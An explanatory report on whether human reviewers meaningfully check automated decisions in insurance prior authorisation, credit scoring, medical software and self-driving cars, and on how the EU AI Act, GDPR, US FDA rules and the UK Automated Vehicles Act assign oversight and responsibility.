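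But the companies' pay may encourage refusals, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a refusal if the patient wins on appeal, but if only one in eight wrongly refused patients appealed, a company would still be paid for seven of every eight wrongful refusals. CMS also audits decisions and lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the digital rights group EFF. A company that makes many inaccurate decisions can also lose its place in the programme, which may be a stronger deterrent.

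EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. These numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes a March 2026 letter in which CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions".

Backlogs also built up. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. CMS told Genzeon, the company in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). A deadline protects patients from long waits, but it also pressures a company with too few clinicians to spend less time on each refusal. Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, warned before the launch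 that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request until it was. Automatic approval should have prevented wrong refusals, but patients still faced delays. Innovaccer's online portal missed its extended February deadline. In feedback from March that EFF obtained, one provider described waiting more than a month and a half on some cases and having to cancel needed operations.

The best evidence on WISeR's effects so far comes from a study in *JAMA*, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the programme probably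 caused the drop.

The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, as companies fixed their problems or doctors learned how to get approval. The study can't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. It also measured the whole programme, including the extra paperwork that may have discouraged doctors from requesting approval, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the clinicians' reviews.

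### Making disagreement easier

The pressures on reviewers differ between these jobs, but in each of them disagreement takes more effort than going along:

| Reviewer | Easiest action | What the alternative costs | When a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank analyst | Close the alert | An investigation and a written report | Rarely, unless police or auditors find the crime |
| Doctor prescribing a drug | Dismiss the warning | Time to choose another drug or dose | If someone links later harm to the drug |
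| Cigna doctor using PXDX | Sign the batch | Opening files, and a slower monthly scorecard | If the patient appeals, which Cigna expected of 5% |
| naviHealth employee | Keep to the projected stay | Allegedly, a missed target and possible discipline | If the patient appeals |

Appeals are a poor way for reviewers to learn about their mistakes. Customers appealed only about 0.2% of the 49 million refusals that US insurers issued in 2021, according to PBS News Hour, and the doctor who signed a refusal may never hear the outcome of an appeal. An insurer could send a random sample of refusals to independent doctors and tell the original reviewers the results. It could also plant errors, as airports do to test their screeners, to check whether reviewers are reading the files.

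There is evidence that doctors accept more drug warnings when the warnings are graded by severity and interrupt them less often. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One presented every warning in the same way, and the other made the most serious warnings harder to dismiss and the least serious ones less intrusive. Doctors accepted 34% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and 100% at the second, but the second hospital's software didn't let them go ahead with the most dangerous combinations. Acceptance of moderately severe warnings, which doctors could still dismiss, was also higher at the second hospital, at 29% compared with 10%. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

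Changing what reviewers are paid for may help too. The Chinese lender got more value from what its loan officers knew about borrowers when it began to judge them on defaults as well as approvals. Medicare could test this in WISeR by paying some companies the same amount for every correct decision, approval or refusal, and comparing their refusals with those of companies paid from savings.

An organisation can also work out in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. If 20 doctors each have 30 hours a week for reviews, and a proper review takes ten minutes, they can handle 3,600 cases a week. If the software sends them 10,000, they will either fall behind, as Waymo's remote assistants did during the San Francisco power cut, or spend less than four minutes on each. The organisation can hire more doctors or send them fewer cases. When a proper review would cost more than the claim,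 an insurer can also pay the claim without one, as Cigna once did.

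## What does the law ask of the human reviewer, and who is held responsible?

Laws on human review mostly require that a person be able to understand, question and override a system, but they rarely require evidence that the person catches its errors. When something goes wrong, the reviewer, their employer or the company that built the system may be held responsible, depending on the country and the sector.

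### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A software company might be the provider of a credit model and a bank the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the human oversight rule, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that reviewers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

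- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list doesn't mention time, so a doctor who signs refusals in batches may have all five abilities but too little time to use them. The general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" might rule this out, but regulators and courts haven't yet decided how much time that requires.

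Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank must also tell loan applicants if it uses high-risk AI to help decide their applications.

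Authority may be the hardest of these to prove. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not what happens to them when they disagree with the software. The EDPS warns that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

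McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is or how the requirement will be enforced. The second complaint is overstated, because regulators will be able to fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. But they would need a way to tell whether a reviewer's authority is real or only formal. A record of overrides, and of how managers responded to them, would be better evidence of this than an organisation chart.

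The rule on automation bias looks weak. It requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of the bias, but the physicians in Pakistan did worse with planted errors despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can warn a loan officer about over-reliance, but the bank sets the officer's workload and deadlines.

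Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for law enforcement and border control. When Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers with difficult photographs, the volunteers missed 21% of false matches at the strictest settings. If two volunteers made independent mistakes, both would miss only about 4%. But the volunteers also failed to accept a third of the true matches, so a pair would fail to confirm more than half of them. A second reviewer therefore helps most when wrongly accepting a match is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

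### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Software | Treatment under the AI Act | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scores consumers for credit | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
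| Sets priorities among emergency patients | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs an outside body's assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Checks health insurance claims for a private insurer | Outside the insurance category | – |
| Drives a car | Mostly left to vehicle law | – |

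A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline updated that month in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to human oversight.

Many existing systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a lender is already using a credit model on 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will apply only once someone significantly changes the model's design. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same model to new customers. This exemption spares companies from rebuilding software that works, but gives them a reason to put off improvements that would trigger the oversight rules. Existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to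 comply.

The credit category covers scores for people, not companies, so it would not include the suppliers who adjusted their business customers' credit limits. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts software that detects financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the category includes scores that an agency produces and a lender uses, but not software that values collateral or monitors existing borrowers. The same guidance excludes health insurance claims from the insurance category, even though a refusal can affect someone's use of their insurance. A European insurer could therefore probably use a tool like nH Predict on its claims without meeting Article 14, while California's law on coverage denials would require a clinician to make the decision.

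The AI Act's requirements apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess such devices, points out. That could change before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's duties there, including those in Article 14. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

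Article 14, the Act's oversight rule, does not apply to cars, because EU vehicle safety law is in a part of the Act's annex to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Union expects sector laws of this kind to adopt matching requirements "in due course", but until they do, the rule won't protect the driver of a partially automated car.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

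Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refused loan can. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

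The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. A lender could try to avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" between the score and the refusal letter. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for decisions in which people just go along with a system's recommendation. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated by itself.

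The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the weight it gave to each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Any other reading would have left a gap, because Article 22 would have bound only the lender, which couldn't explain the score, and not the agency that understood it.

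This is a test of reliance, not accuracy, and reliance is hard to measure from outcomes alone. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may be copying the score, or they may have read every file and found 98 bad risks. The lender could find out which by recording what officers looked at and how long they took, or by planting some good applications with wrongly low scores. If officers refused those too, they would be drawing strongly on the score, regardless of the lender's policy.

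In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that they weren't creditworthy enough. The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

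If an applicant learns that €200 more in monthly income would have changed the result, they can check whether the agency recorded their income correctly, and a loan officer with the same explanation can correct any mistake. The explanation doesn't show whether the model gives income the right weight, so someone still has to test the model across many borrowers.

Britain inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The involvement of the hiring manager in the ICO's example, who rejects every candidate the software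 scores "red", would not count.

The same act also now lets British lenders fully automate significant decisions in most cases, provided that they inform applicants and let them make their case, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A lender can therefore stop nominally reviewing every application and have its staff focus on people who object. But this helps only applicants who know they can object and find the time to do it.

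### Software that a clinician could check

In the US, a clinician's ability to check software can determine whether it counts as a medical device at all. Under a law from 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
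3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued new guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the fourth, developers should explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version, which expected software to offer several options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

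Software that meets the exemption's conditions can reach clinics without the FDA first examining whether it is safe and effective, so the clinician's review replaces the regulator's. The exemption assumes that a clinician who can review the basis of advice will notice when the advice is wrong, but physicians in the planted-error trials had the full case description and still followed bad recommendations. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians' review works has to measure it.

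The exemption does not cover some of the riskiest uses. Software that reads mammograms is still a device because it analyses images. The FDA has also treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, since a clinician in an emergency may have no time to examine the reasoning. This doesn't help a doctor whose decision is not urgent but who has little time to examine the reasoning because 30 other patients are waiting.

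### Making a company answer for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is based on the opposite assumption, that people shouldn't have to supervise a car that drives itself. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in case they need to intervene immediately. The government must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

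For each self-driving car it authorises, the government will hold a company responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. They can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, so if it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. The user still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and be fit to drive.

The car may prompt the user to take over, but it must give them enough time and keep driving safely until that time runs out. The user then becomes responsible for the driving again. The car must also be able to cope if the user doesn't respond. These rules match the evidence on takeovers. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This would include the work of remote assistants.

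Regulators will be able to fine an authorised company, require it to fix the fault, or suspend its authorisation. A manager whom the company nominates can be prosecuted if the company hides or falsifies safety information. The Act also bans marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself when it can't. That risk was part of the US regulator's concern about the name "Autopilot". In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

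The British Act settles responsibility in advance for cars that need no supervision, but its protection does not cover people who must supervise the car. Their responsibility is largely unchanged, so a driver using partial automation remains fully responsible as the driver, as would a test operator like the one in Tempe. In the US, prosecutors charged that operator but not Uber, while a Florida jury made Tesla pay for a third of the harm in the Key Largo crash.

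### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to illustrate how the nearest person ends up with the blame. A valve stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out because the light tracked the signal to close the valve, not the valve's position. Operators misread the situation and made it worse, and early accounts blamed them. They did make mistakes, but the panel's designers had made those mistakes likely.

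Laws that require a reviewer can have the same effect, because they create a person to blame. In the US, a doctor who accepts wrong advice from exempt software may struggle to defend the decision in court, because the exemption depends on the doctor being able to check the advice. The developer can point out that it explained the basis for that advice. Before investigators treat the reviewer as the main cause of the harm, they should therefore ask whether an ordinary person in that job could have prevented it.

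Legislators can also give injured people someone else to claim against. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software will be able to claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

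Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies may therefore do harm by making it easier for agencies to justify flawed tools. An agency whose risk score is unreliable or discriminatory can say that a person always makes the final decision, and the public may stop asking whether the agency should use the score at all.

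Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. The AI Act does not go this far, since Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

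MASAI shows that a health service can get such evidence, but the trial took years and enrolled more than 100,000 women. A small bank or clinic could run a cheaper test, such as planting a few hundred errors to see how many its reviewers catch. A strict rule requiring evidence could also keep out a useful tool while leaving in place unaided human decisions that nobody has tested either. Green's proposal is strongest for decisions people can't avoid, such as those on welfare benefits. It fits private lenders less well, because their customers don't vote on how they operate, but a financial regulator could still demand the evidence.

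Crootof and colleagues trace the problem to legislators' assumption that, because people are good at judgement and machines at consistency, a combination should have both strengths. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They warn, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that a hybrid can instead produce "the worst of both worlds", with people slowing down the software while adding their own biases. They argue that lawmakers should decide what role the person is meant to serve, then regulate the person, the software and their working conditions as one system.

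By that standard, the laws differ a good deal:

| Law | The person's task | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reduce risks to health, safety and rights | How many errors they must catch, and how much time they need |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene when someone objects | What the intervention must involve |
| US decision-support exemption | Judge advice independently | Whether clinicians do so in practice |
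| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Take over after adequate notice | Little for self-driving cars; it doesn't change the driver's task in partial automation |

The British Act comes closest to what Crootof and colleagues want, because it gives the person a limited task and requires the car to make that task possible. Trading rules similarly use automatic limits to control individual orders and make named people responsible for those limits.

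### The case for a hearing and an answerable person

These criticisms mostly assume that a reviewer is there to make decisions more accurate. Even when it doesn't make them more accurate, human review can give people a hearing and someone who must answer for the decision. Treating a person only as a row of data can be disrespectful even if the decision is correct, and software can't apologise, lose a licence or give evidence in court.

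People should still have a right to a hearing even though reviewers have often been found to make a good system worse, but that right doesn't justify having a person approve every case. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year. Reviewing every refusal for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours, and most applicants would never meet the reviewer. If 4% of them asked for a 45-minute hearing, the lender would need 300 hours, and each of those 400 people would get a real conversation. Article 22 and the new British rules both broadly support hearings on request.

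Hearings can't replace checks for errors. Insurance appeals are rare, which suggests that few people would ask for a hearing. People who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights are probably less likely to complain. The lender would still need to examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested.

The person held responsible doesn't have to be the one who handled the case. A bank could make a senior manager responsible for its credit model, including the refusals that loan officers merely passed on. This is fairer and more likely to prevent further mistakes, because the manager can change the cut-off, hire more staff or withdraw the software, and a junior officer can't.

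The person holding a hearing has to be able to change the outcome. If a lender holds 400 hearings and reverses none of its decisions, every refusal may have been right, or its staff may have no real power to reverse one. An independent reviewer could find out which by reading a sample of the files without seeing the result. A hearing with someone who can't change the decision may be worse than an openly automated refusal, because the applicant may believe that they have used their right to be heard.
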